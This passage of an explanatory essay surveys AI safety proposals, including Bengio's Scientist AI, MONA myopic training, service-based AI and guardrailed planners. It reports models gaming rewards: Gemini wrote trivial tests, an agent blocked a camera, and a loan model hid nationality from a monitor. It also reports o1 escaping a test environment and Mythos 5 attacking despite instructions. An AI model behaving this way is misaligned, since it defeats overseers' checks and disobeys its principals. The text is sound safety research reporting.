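This doesn't guarantee that "the brakes are sound" will mean to the system what it means to people. It could instead mean "a respected mechanic would call the brakes sound", which is true in nearly all the same cases. Bengio and colleagues reply that one fact about the brakes explains reports, translations, measurements and accidents more compactly than a separate account of what each person would say. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test, for instance by asking the system about both versions of a claim and checking that its answers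 differ where they should.

Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualisation must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it. The job is far too big for people to do by hand, so another AI will probably have to label the data. If that AI mistakes claims for facts, the Predictor will learn them as facts. Contested values are a separate problem because the data can record that someone called torture wrong without settling whether it is. The researchers offer no guarantee that the system would find the moral truth.

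### The estimator and the generator

The 2026 design has an estimator that gives probabilities (the Predictor in the safety case) and a generator that suggests what to consider (the Explainer).

Suppose someone asks whether van 7 will fail its inspection. The Explainer might propose the statement "the brake pads are worn". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, then estimates that the van will fail with probability 0.9 if the pads are worn and 0.1 if they aren't. The overall probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. For harder questions, the Explainer proposes several sets of statements, and the system averages the results. Users can also inspect the statements as an explanation of the answer.

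Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument from the generator. But the generator also chooses which considerations the estimator sees. This wouldn't matter for a perfectly consistent estimator, which would reach the same total however the question was split into cases. Real estimators are inconsistent, which makes the generator useful but also means that a biased generator could change the answer by leaving considerations out.

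Bengio and colleagues argue that this design loses no ability in principle, because contextualisation only adds information to the text, so a good enough Predictor could still work out which word a person would write next. They have not tested whether it would do so as well as a language model trained with the same computing power. The full design starts from a randomly initialised network rather than an existing language model, which may already have learned human-like goals. In the short term, the 2025 proposal is to adapt existing language models to check other systems, which would give weaker assurances.

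### Training that ignores what answers do

Consequence-invariant training never uses the effects of a model's deployed outputs to select or update the model. Bengio and colleagues apply this restriction to the score, the rule for adjusting parameters and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers can't pick the version whose published forecasts turned out best, because a forecaster can do well by influencing events. They may still add what happened after deployment to the data for a later training run, in the same form as any other observation.

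Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, which they illustrate with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. A Predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the number will go up, and people's reactions make the actual chance equal to the forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. Both forecasts would be accurate, so no test of accuracy would reveal the goal.

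The definition uses symmetry to rule this out. The number starts at zero and nothing in the setup favours up over down, so swapping the two produces an equally likely future. A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two futures alike, so if it announces 75 per cent when the number is 5, it must announce 25 per cent when the number is −5. The Predictor steering towards 10 breaks this rule because it announces 75 per cent in both cases, but one steering towards zero satisfies it because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

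Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The protection is weak wherever the world has few such symmetries. They require the symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces, because a partly trained network will make lopsided errors by chance. They also concede that the property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour.

### Forecasting its own influence

A Predictor that ignored its own effects would misjudge any event that depends on its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it to treat each published answer as an intervention, a change made from outside. A high forecast of a petrol shortage is normally evidence that the town's tanks were already low. If a radio station chose its forecast by spinning a wheel, the forecast would be no evidence about the tanks, but motorists would still react to it. An intervention question, written with the symbol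 "do", is only about that reaction.

In the earlier petrol example, announcing a probability *p* made the actual probability of a shortage 0.3 + 0.5*p*. If asked how likely a shortage would be if the station announced 0.8, a good Predictor answers 0.7. Training scores that answer against the Bayesian posterior, so the answer gets the top score whatever the station later broadcasts. The Predictor can therefore learn exactly how motorists react to announcements without being rewarded for influencing them.

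The scaffold chooses which forecast to broadcast. It looks for one that would still be right after people heard it, which here is 0.6. For the earlier bank run, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all be right. The safety case allows the scaffold to choose the least harmful of these, 10 per cent, as long as the rule is explicit and people can audit it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. That would probably be 60 per cent, and the bank would then face a run six times in ten instead of one time in ten. Complete neutrality about outcomes can do harm, so it is sensible to put a preference here, in code that people can read.

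The Predictor also has to learn about interventions before it has published anything. Bengio and colleagues suggest including small artificial cases in the training data, and they assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past. For that to hold, motorists, for example, would have to react to an AI's forecast much as they reacted to earlier forecasts from people. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating questions about interventions accurately an open problem.

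The original 2025 proposal described a system with no built-in situational awareness and suggested asking it about imagined worlds in which its output had no effect. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself is philosophically difficult. The 2026 version no longer depends on that idea, because its Predictor can model its own influence. It depends instead on training that gives the Predictor no reason to use that knowledge.

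### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if people see the answer and if they don't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, α. (The odds are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.) If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent without the answer and 0.2 per cent with it, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, so a scaffold with α set to 0.5 would withhold the answer.

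This makes the guarded system sensitive to consequences by design. Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction, because the preference against harm is in the scaffold and the Predictor only supplies the probabilities. Designers still have to specify which harms count. They also have to make sure that withholding an answer is safe, which it isn't if the answer is a warning about a van's brakes.

Answers that are each acceptable could together create an unacceptable risk. If a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total rise is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million chance of harm becomes about 2 per cent. The safety case must therefore also assume that a guarded system with perfectly honest probabilities would keep the total increase within a limit, A_safe. Designers must check this assumption separately for each use.

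### The bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe, according to the Bayesian posterior. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss, which here measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when networks are randomly initialised, before any training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

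If at most one Predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then at most one in a billion is dangerous in each band after training. The overall share can't exceed one in a billion either, however training spreads Predictors among the bands, which completes the proof. The theorem is correct, but its implications for real systems depend entirely on how small the share is before training and how much training can multiply it.

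Comparing Predictors within a band, where all are about equally accurate, separates danger from ability. C_bad counts only a change in the dangerous share of those Predictors. It excludes the vast increase in the share of accurate networks that training is meant to produce.

But R_shell is hard to estimate for the low-loss bands, which matter most. A random network almost never predicts well, and does so only by luck. Nobody can draw enough random networks to find one that does, let alone count how many of these are dangerous.

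### A case with a thousand dimensions

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues derive a formula for an idealised band. Each Predictor in it is a point on the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions. The centre is the honest posterior, and each dimension is one way of deviating from it. Only *m* of the dimensions matter for the harm. A Predictor is dangerous if at least a share *v* of its squared deviation lies in those *m* dimensions. The average share is *m*/*d*, and if *v* is above this average, the proportion of dangerous Predictors is at most

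exp{−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/(*m*/*d*)) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *m*/*d*))]}

For example, if *d* = 1,000, *m* = 10 and *v* = 0.1, the average share is 0.01, so a dangerous Predictor must put ten times the average share of its error in the harmful dimensions. The expression in square brackets is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.1445. Multiplying by 500 gives about 72, so the proportion of Predictors that are dangerous is at most about e^−72, which is less than one in 10³¹.

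The result is very sensitive to how concentrated the error must be to cause harm:

| Share of the error in harmful dimensions that makes a Predictor dangerous | Exponent | Dangerous proportion, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | about 4 in 10³² |
| 5% | 21 | about 1 in a billion |
| 2% | 2 | about 14% |

The limit also depends on how many sets of dimensions could cause the harm. If any ten of the thousand dimensions would be enough, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. Adding up the risk from all of them takes 54 off the exponent of 72 and leaves a limit of about one in 90 million. Bengio and colleagues expect far fewer harmful sets than this, but they have not counted them for any real harm.

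Training adds another exponent, *K*, which measures how much it raises the proportion of dangerous Predictors in a band. With a single harmful pattern, the limit becomes e^(*K* − 72). Dangerous Predictors are still extremely rare if *K* is 5, but if *K* is 72, the limit is 1 and no longer guarantees that they are rare.

An enrichment of e^72 takes only 104 doublings. In the earlier made-up example of reinforcement learning, the strategy of working for the grader doubled its odds every 100 rounds, so 10,400 rounds would be enough. The safety case therefore depends on the assumption that training doesn't keep favouring dangerous Predictors, even slightly, over equally accurate harmless ones.

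Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that consequence-invariant training contains no signal about harm. Any enrichment would have to come from an accidental correlation between danger and something that affects training, such as the shape of the loss around a network. They expect *K* to be roughly proportional to *m*, the number of harmful dimensions. That proportionality wouldn't settle the illustration, where a *K* of 7.2 per harmful dimension cancels the whole effect. It would help much more in a larger space, since with 10,000 dimensions and the same *m* and *v*, the exponent is about 1,833.

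A real Predictor can answer an enormous number of questions, which favours Bengio and colleagues' argument. But its answers aren't independent. Changing a network's answer about brake fluid will also change thousands of related answers, so the number of dimensions that vary independently may be much smaller. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful deviations lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

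Training is sometimes accidentally correlated with harm. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it became hostile in unrelated conversations, although nothing in the training rewarded hostility. The model was probably imitating villains, which contextualisation is meant to prevent, so the result may not apply to a Predictor. But it shows that *K* isn't necessarily small just because training doesn't reward harm.

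### One goal, many errors

The most familiar worry is that training could produce an inner optimiser, the kind of internal search Hubinger and colleagues described. Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound applies whatever causes the harmful answers. An inner optimiser would still have to label many dangerous actions as safe, in a consistent pattern, while predicting well enough to keep its loss within a low range.

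To illustrate how rare this should be, they describe a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Causing severe harm might require 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors in the band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, but the result in the example depends heavily on whether they are. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a single flaw that makes it treat a certain kind of manipulative reply as harmless. That flaw then causes all 10,000 errors, and at least one Predictor in a million is dangerous. A goal can be this kind of common cause, because one preference can change thousands of answers in the same direction, and so can an ordinary false belief. The geometric argument applies to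 errors that would have to line up by chance, but it doesn't establish how often training produces a network whose errors all have the same cause.

The 2025 proposal also uses the prior to argue against hidden goals. A theory that includes an agent with a secret agenda takes more bits to write down, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability 1,024-fold, so elaborate agendas are unlikely in the ideal posterior. This argument is weaker for the network that approximates the posterior, because training doesn't directly penalise the length of the program its parameters contain.

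Some harms need very few errors. If the scaffold queries a model about whether a DNA sequence is dangerous, one wrong "no" could be enough. The safety case covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it applies much better to slow manipulation or a gradual build-up of power than to a single answer with lethal consequences.

### Knowledge that stays inside

A Predictor might represent internally that a plan is harmful and still give it a low probability of harm. Getting a system to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language and that the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons determine the result. To wrongly rate a plan as safe, the Predictor would then have to give false probabilities for the reasons, which would conflict with its other answers and raise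 the loss.

They say this only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that no sentence in its explanations expresses. Their theorem doesn't need a full solution, since it limits harmful answers whatever knowledge the network contains. But that limit depends on C_bad and R_shell, so doubts about those factors apply here too. Bengio was more confident in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, saying he was more convinced than ever that people can build completely trustworthy machines. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the safety case rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

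### Limited data and computing power

Nobody can calculate the Bayesian posterior exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible theory. More computing power brings the Predictor closer to the posterior, and in the limit its guarded deployment is as safe as guarded deployment of the posterior itself. This result holds without any assumption about C_bad, but it doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

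For a Predictor with limited computing power, Bengio and colleagues recommend safety margins. If the firm accepts a 1 per cent risk and the Predictor's estimates can be wrong by half a percentage point, the guardrail should block anything with an estimated risk above 0.5 per cent. Setting the margin requires knowing how large the error can be. The 2025 proposal compares the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and acknowledges that training can miss some good theories entirely. If the missing theory is the one in which the brake fluid corrodes the pipes, the error could be almost 50 percentage points.

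Bengio and colleagues also prove that overconfident answers become rare with more training if the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The proof may not cover questions from another AI seeking approval for an action, which may be unusual. Even if the guardrail wrongly approves only one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that submits 10,000 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting one through.

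More computing power also can't make up for missing data. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a Predictor can count as safe and still cause a disaster that nothing in the data indicated. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised the related problem that several world models might fit the data and give different but consistent answers, and a superintelligent system could pick among them without anyone noticing. Averaging over the models removes that choice from the ideal target, but a network that only approximates the average may still have some of it.

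LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That is plausible for a Predictor whose predictions are close to the posterior, because deception would make it less accurate. But the design might still make the system less capable, since nobody has compared a full Predictor with an ordinary language model of the same size.

### What the safety case excludes

The theorem is about goals that arise inside a single Predictor, so it doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. The Predictor's answer to "which of these compounds is most poisonous?" is useful to a murderer because it is accurate. To limit such misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, allow the public to ask only about facts, and prohibit questions about what an expert would do.

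The theorem also doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, adversarial questions, or data that someone has chosen to steer the result. Bengio and colleagues think contextualisation would help against planted instructions, because the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote. They leave the analysis to future work.

They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several Predictors interact, which matters because LawZero wants to use one Scientist AI to check another. If two systems each miss 1 per cent of harmful answers and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 10,000, but copies with the same training miss the same 1 per cent. The critic on LessWrong also thought that asking a system to imagine that its answers had no effect would fail if several systems colluded.

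Agents built on top of the Predictor are the largest exclusion. A scaffold can use an honest Predictor to find the action that would best achieve a goal, and the whole system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the plan does not account for the consequences of success and will run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI.

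### Checking that a system has no goals

The safety case suggests an experiment that could prove it wrong. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, sort them into bands by loss and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. But if 1,000 independently trained Predictors were all safe, researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent are dangerous, a bound far above e^−72. Training a frontier-sized system a thousand times would also be far too expensive, and testers would have to judge danger without knowing the true posterior.

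Researchers could also look for a goal by changing what depends on an answer while keeping the evidence the same. Publishing an answer can't change the past, so a Predictor asked whether van 7's brakes were worn last Tuesday should give the same probability whether its answer will stay secret, appear in a newspaper or lead to its own shutdown. If the probability changes, something other than the evidence is affecting it. An unchanged probability wouldn't rule out a goal, since the Predictor may have one that its answer to this question doesn't affect.

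Looking inside the network could help, but showing that a goal is absent is harder than finding one. A good Predictor has to represent deception and self-preservation to forecast people and other AI systems, so finding those concepts in its internal activity would be little evidence that it has goals of its own. To rule out such goals, researchers would have to show that the concepts influence the Predictor's answers only as facts about the people and systems it is forecasting.

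Current methods can't show that a trained system has no goals of its own. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that the parameters and internal activity of neural networks are not interpretable by default. Researchers can detect some specific things, such as the signs of grader awareness that a monitor found in Claude Opus 4.8, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found planned rhymes in only about half of Claude 3.5 Haiku's poems, and the model may have improvised the others or planned them in a way the researchers couldn't see. A monitor that often catches bad intentions is useful for overseeing an agent at work, but showing that a system has no goals would require ruling out any the monitor missed.

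Models may also detect some kinds of inspection. In the experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page, which tested language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and not the Predictor, researchers masked the models' internal activity or added noise to it. The models could then identify the affected sentence, often perfectly. Developers sometimes use this kind of masking in training, so a model might learn to distinguish training from deployment even when the text is identical.

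The training process is easier to audit. An auditor can read the code and confirm that no score, parameter update or choice between saved versions uses the effects of deployed answers. But the code doesn't record every decision. If LawZero trained five Predictors and kept the one whose published forecasts its customers liked best, the code would pass the audit even though LawZero had selected a Predictor for its effects on people.

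## Can planning be limited without losing competence?

Nobody can yet confirm that a trained system has no goals, so designers could instead accept that it plans and limit how far ahead it plans. But a crude limit reduces competence too much. For example, a delivery planner that looks only one junction ahead sends vans into dead ends.

Researchers have proposed more careful limits. Training can score each step separately, so that it never reinforces a plan with a distant payoff. Developers can give a system a narrow task with a fixed amount of time and computing power. Or they can build in rules about which plans it may select, without limiting how far ahead it searches.

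### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a check now to exploit it later. Each step can look harmless, so people may not notice the hack and penalise it. The Google DeepMind team's method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to stop a system from learning such hacks even if nobody can detect them.

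Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the rewards at three successive steps, it credits the first action with *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃. MONA uses *r*₁ + *a*₁ instead, where *a*₁ is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to. LawZero's training also ignores the effects of a system's outputs, but MONA is for systems that act.

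In one of the team's tests, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with its expected output. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The setup imitates a future in which people rely on an AI to help define good results.

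The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose careful tests are rated 0.95 and the model's program passes 70 per cent of them, while trivial tests are rated 0.85 and the program passes them all. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the total reward is 0.095 + 0.70 = 0.795 with careful tests and 0.085 + 1 = 1.085 with trivial ones, so training favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for the first step, which is then 0.095 for careful tests and 0.085 for trivial ones, so training favours careful tests.

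The real training runs went much the same way. After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed every test. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later the model usually repeated one test and wrote a program that always returned the same value. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a hidden set of good ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden set, and its program sorted the list. The researchers ran each method ten times.

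This success depends partly on the rater. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test is still correct, so MONA would not favour careful tests if the rater scored only correctness. Lindner agreed that training would then favour neither kind and the model would probably keep its initial habits. He thought the rater had favoured thorough tests without being told to, just as a person might find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried a rater that scored only correctness.

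MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the second step, the model sometimes wrote a program that hard-coded the expected answer to each test input. The length penalty discouraged this because each additional test makes such a program longer, but fewer tests or a weaker penalty could make the hack return. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect such tricks more easily when they have only one step to inspect.

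### A camera and two boxes

Another of the team's environments is a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes and a hole. The program should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original result from the team's released data, then replaced the overseer with simple classifiers trained to supply the approval. The original overseer was close to perfect because the team calculated its approval from a program that already played as they intended.

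| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with the original overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about MONA, although it looks like a large loss of competence. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setting once. A program that usually fails at the task also has little opportunity to cheat at it. Longer training might bring back the ability, the cheating, or both.

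Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a program that always blocked the camera, and the training removed that behavior. So the method can remove the hack from a system that already uses it, as well as steer a system away from discovering it.

They could also extend the period over which rewards counted, from one step to the whole game. Longer periods generally made the program better at the task and more likely to block the camera. The safe period was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps. Outside a toy environment, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes. Looking further ahead also doesn't always raise the score. In one small example the team constructed, a program scores 91 if it looks one step ahead but −91 if it looks two steps ahead, because the tempting second step leads to a trap.

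### What the overseer can foresee

MONA moves long-range planning from the system to its overseer, so the system's ability depends on which steps the overseer can recognise as good. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of "Move 37", which experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have struggled to learn that move, because people could not foresee its value.

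The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, noted that Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it. Some of Go programs' surprising openings also make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. An overseer who could explore a few continuations might therefore approve many moves that no person would have thought of. Filan proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how much better than the amateur it could become.

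Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the overseer can calculate how well an expert would do after each possible action, a system that picks the action with the best prospects will on average match or beat the expert. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain would be. Lindner expects it to be large for research, because he often recognises an excellent proposal that he could not have written.

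If overseers rely on results to improve their judgement, the hacks can return. In the team's third environment, a model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

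The researchers then changed the source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and approved the summary if the copy made the right decision. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to signal nationality, because the signal helped the copy. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the signal would correctly bet on a high score, and an overseer who trusted the market would reward the signal even though neither the traders nor the overseer had described it.

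Richard Ngo had made a broader objection in 2020, that an overseer who approves a step has to predict where it leads and can be wrong. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and its overseer approves it because they expect a bestseller, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The overseer has then rewarded the first step of a long manipulation. Lindner accepted that a system could get the highest reward this way, but thought training was unlikely to produce such a strategy, because its early steps would usually look strange or useless.

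Filan suggested that the most dangerous overseer is one with partial foresight, who can tell that a plan will produce good figures but not how. An overseer who doesn't see that a trick will succeed won't reward it, and one who understands the trick will reject it. Partial foresight could easily arise when a plan hands the work to another program or company. An overseer might confirm that the program has the right instructions and approve the plan, without being able to predict how the program will carry them out.

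The length of a step matters too. Lindner gives the example of an agent that works for an hour before someone judges whether its approach is sound, instead of working for a day towards a final score. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. That might be a morning's routes for a delivery planner, but only a few seconds for a system that can write and run malicious code, in which case judging every step would take more effort than the work is worth.

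Even perfect use of MONA removes only a training incentive. Claude's rhymes showed that a model can learn to plan ahead even though its training scores one word at a time. A model could also keep a goal from earlier training and pursue it through steps the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures they expect developers to catch by monitoring.

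### Many small services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get very capable AI from a large collection of services instead of a single general agent. Each service would have a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a design for faults. It would receive its input, use a limited amount of time and computing power, deliver its output and stop. The collection would be general because some services would develop new ones as people needed them.

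Drexler thought strong optimisation could even make such a service safer. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, but training it harder to translate well within a fixed budget leaves less room for anything else. He also expected that people could keep services from colluding by giving them different designs and information and limiting their memory and communication with one another.

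The delivery firm could divide its planner in this way. One service forecasts traffic, another proposes routes and a third checks for dangers. Each runs for at most ten seconds and stores nothing afterwards. A short program calls them in turn, measures how late the parcels were and calls them again to find better routes. It can make 8,640 ten-second calls a day. If a bridge closes, the routes change, and if the firm replaces the routing service, the program gives the new one the same target. The system as a whole passes Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent, even if every service fails it.

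A participant in an online discussion of long-range planning said that a language model may have no worrying goal, while the system formed by the model and the program that keeps calling it may have one. The participant added that such a system becomes more useful as it gets better at dealing with obstacles, which encourages people to give it more to do. The result could be dangerous even if nobody trained a network with goals, although the participant expected strong pressures against this outcome.

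Reliability is one source of that encouragement. If a job needs 20 services in a row and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. With 200 services, that falls to about 13 per cent. To do better, a person or a program has to detect each failure, work out what went wrong and find another route to the same result. Whichever does this is steering the whole system towards an outcome.

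Dividing the work still makes the system easier to inspect and control. In the firm's system, the target is a line of ordinary code that people can read and change, whereas they would have to infer a single trained network's target from its behaviour. They can also inspect what passes between the services, or put a person at the point where the system chooses its next plan. This benefit shrinks if the coordinator is a language model with a learned goal.

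### A planner with guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite approach in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His system plans explicitly, and its designers control what it plans for. One module estimates the current state of the world. Another proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states they would lead to, and a cost module assigns each state a cost. The system adjusts the sequence to minimize the total cost. It then carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

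Part of the cost function is hard-wired, and training can't change it. LeCun has since described systems of this kind as objective-driven AI, with guardrail objectives that apply whatever task the user sets. He contrasts them with chatbots, which produce answers word by word without searching for one that meets their rules. Developers train chatbots to behave well, but an unusual prompt may still get around the training. A planner with guardrails would have to check them each time it chose a plan.

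Imagine that the delivery firm scores plans by the total minutes of lateness and adds a charge for every extra car that its navigation app sends past a school. It considers three plans:

| Plan | Minutes late | Extra cars past the school | Cost at 0.1 per car | Cost at 1 per car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave other motorists alone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Send them past the school | 20 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
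| Send them down the lane behind the school | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

If the planner knew only the first two plans, the higher charge would protect the school. But once it finds the plan that uses the lane, it chooses that plan at either charge. Banning extra cars past the school outright wouldn't change this, because using the lane doesn't break the ban. A better search makes the problem worse, since it finds more plans that satisfy the guardrail as written.

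The guardrail also applies only to the states that the world model predicts. If the model fails to predict that motorists will pass the school, the guardrail adds no penalty to the plan. In LeCun's design, the world model also learns its own representation of the world, so to penalise cars near a school, the system needs a component that recognises a school in that representation. That component will probably be another trained network, and it may misidentify schools even if the rule itself is fixed.

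LeCun's architecture is meant to produce an agent, though a constrained one. It has a world model and a cost function to minimise, and it replans whenever something unexpected happens. Choosing its guardrails is therefore a question of authority as well as engineering. The firm knows about late parcels, but the people who live on the lane had no part in writing the cost function. A developer could set some rules for every customer, a regulator could require others, and users could add their own. Somebody would then have to decide which rules take priority when they conflict, because LeCun's mathematics doesn't determine that.

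### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same thing. By "want" he meant only a pattern of behaviour. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say that it wanted to blend them.

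Soares's reasoning starts from the fact that nobody can plan a large project completely in advance. A system that abandons its target at each surprise won't finish, so one that does finish must keep finding new ways to reach the same target. Judged by its behavior, such a system wants that target. Soares added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers trained for. Early humans behaved as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they actually wanted things like food, warmth and friends, and their descendants invented birth control. A system that has become very good at removing obstacles would treat a person trying to switch it off as an obstacle too.

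Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to existing systems in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that longer tasks require more initiative. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test, and an earlier OpenAI model that worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

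If Soares is right, every limit on planning reduces competence, because a system must be able to keep returning to a target to succeed at long, unfamiliar work. Any system that can do this would also want something in the sense he describes.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thought the argument relied on two meanings of "want". If someone asks a language model for ways to achieve X, it will suggest some, and will suggest others if those fail. By Soares's definition it wants X, but its user can make it want Y by typing a different request. Arguments that AI will resist its developers depend on the AI having a goal that people can't change so easily, and its ability to get round obstacles doesn't show that it has one. Christiano did expect more capable systems to want things. He thought a system that earns high rewards in many different settings is especially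 likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it, whether or not its tasks are long.

Another reply drew on the idea behind MONA. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates each hour's work by how much it seems to advance the project. The project may succeed, but training has rewarded the AI only for work that looks promising to the rater, so the AI would be more likely to want the rater's approval than the project's success. The person who suggested this admitted that such feedback might be much less effective than rewarding results.

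A defender of Soares compared this with a company, where employees may not care about the final product but do want to satisfy their managers, who want to satisfy theirs. On this view, the wanting still exists within the chain of command. That seems right, but it also seems to help Christiano's side, because an employee who wants a manager's approval this afternoon has much less reason to resist the project's cancellation than one who wants the project to succeed no matter what.

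### Long tasks in 2026

Soares would expect a system that can finish long tasks to keep returning to its target after setbacks, and recent systems support him well on this point. Claude Mythos 5 did so in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the July cyberattack test.

Mythos 5's goal came from its testers' prompt, and Christiano said a user could redirect this kind of wanting. But the goal was harder to redirect through prompting than he implied, since the model sometimes attacked even after the researchers added an instruction not to.

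Not every capable model behaved this way. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulated scenarios where Mythos 5 often did. Such a gap between models from one developer would be surprising if ability at long tasks determined how ruthlessly a system pursues its target. The comparison is less conclusive because the newer models suspected they were in a test, and the number of attacks doesn't show how much useful work each model could have finished within the rules.

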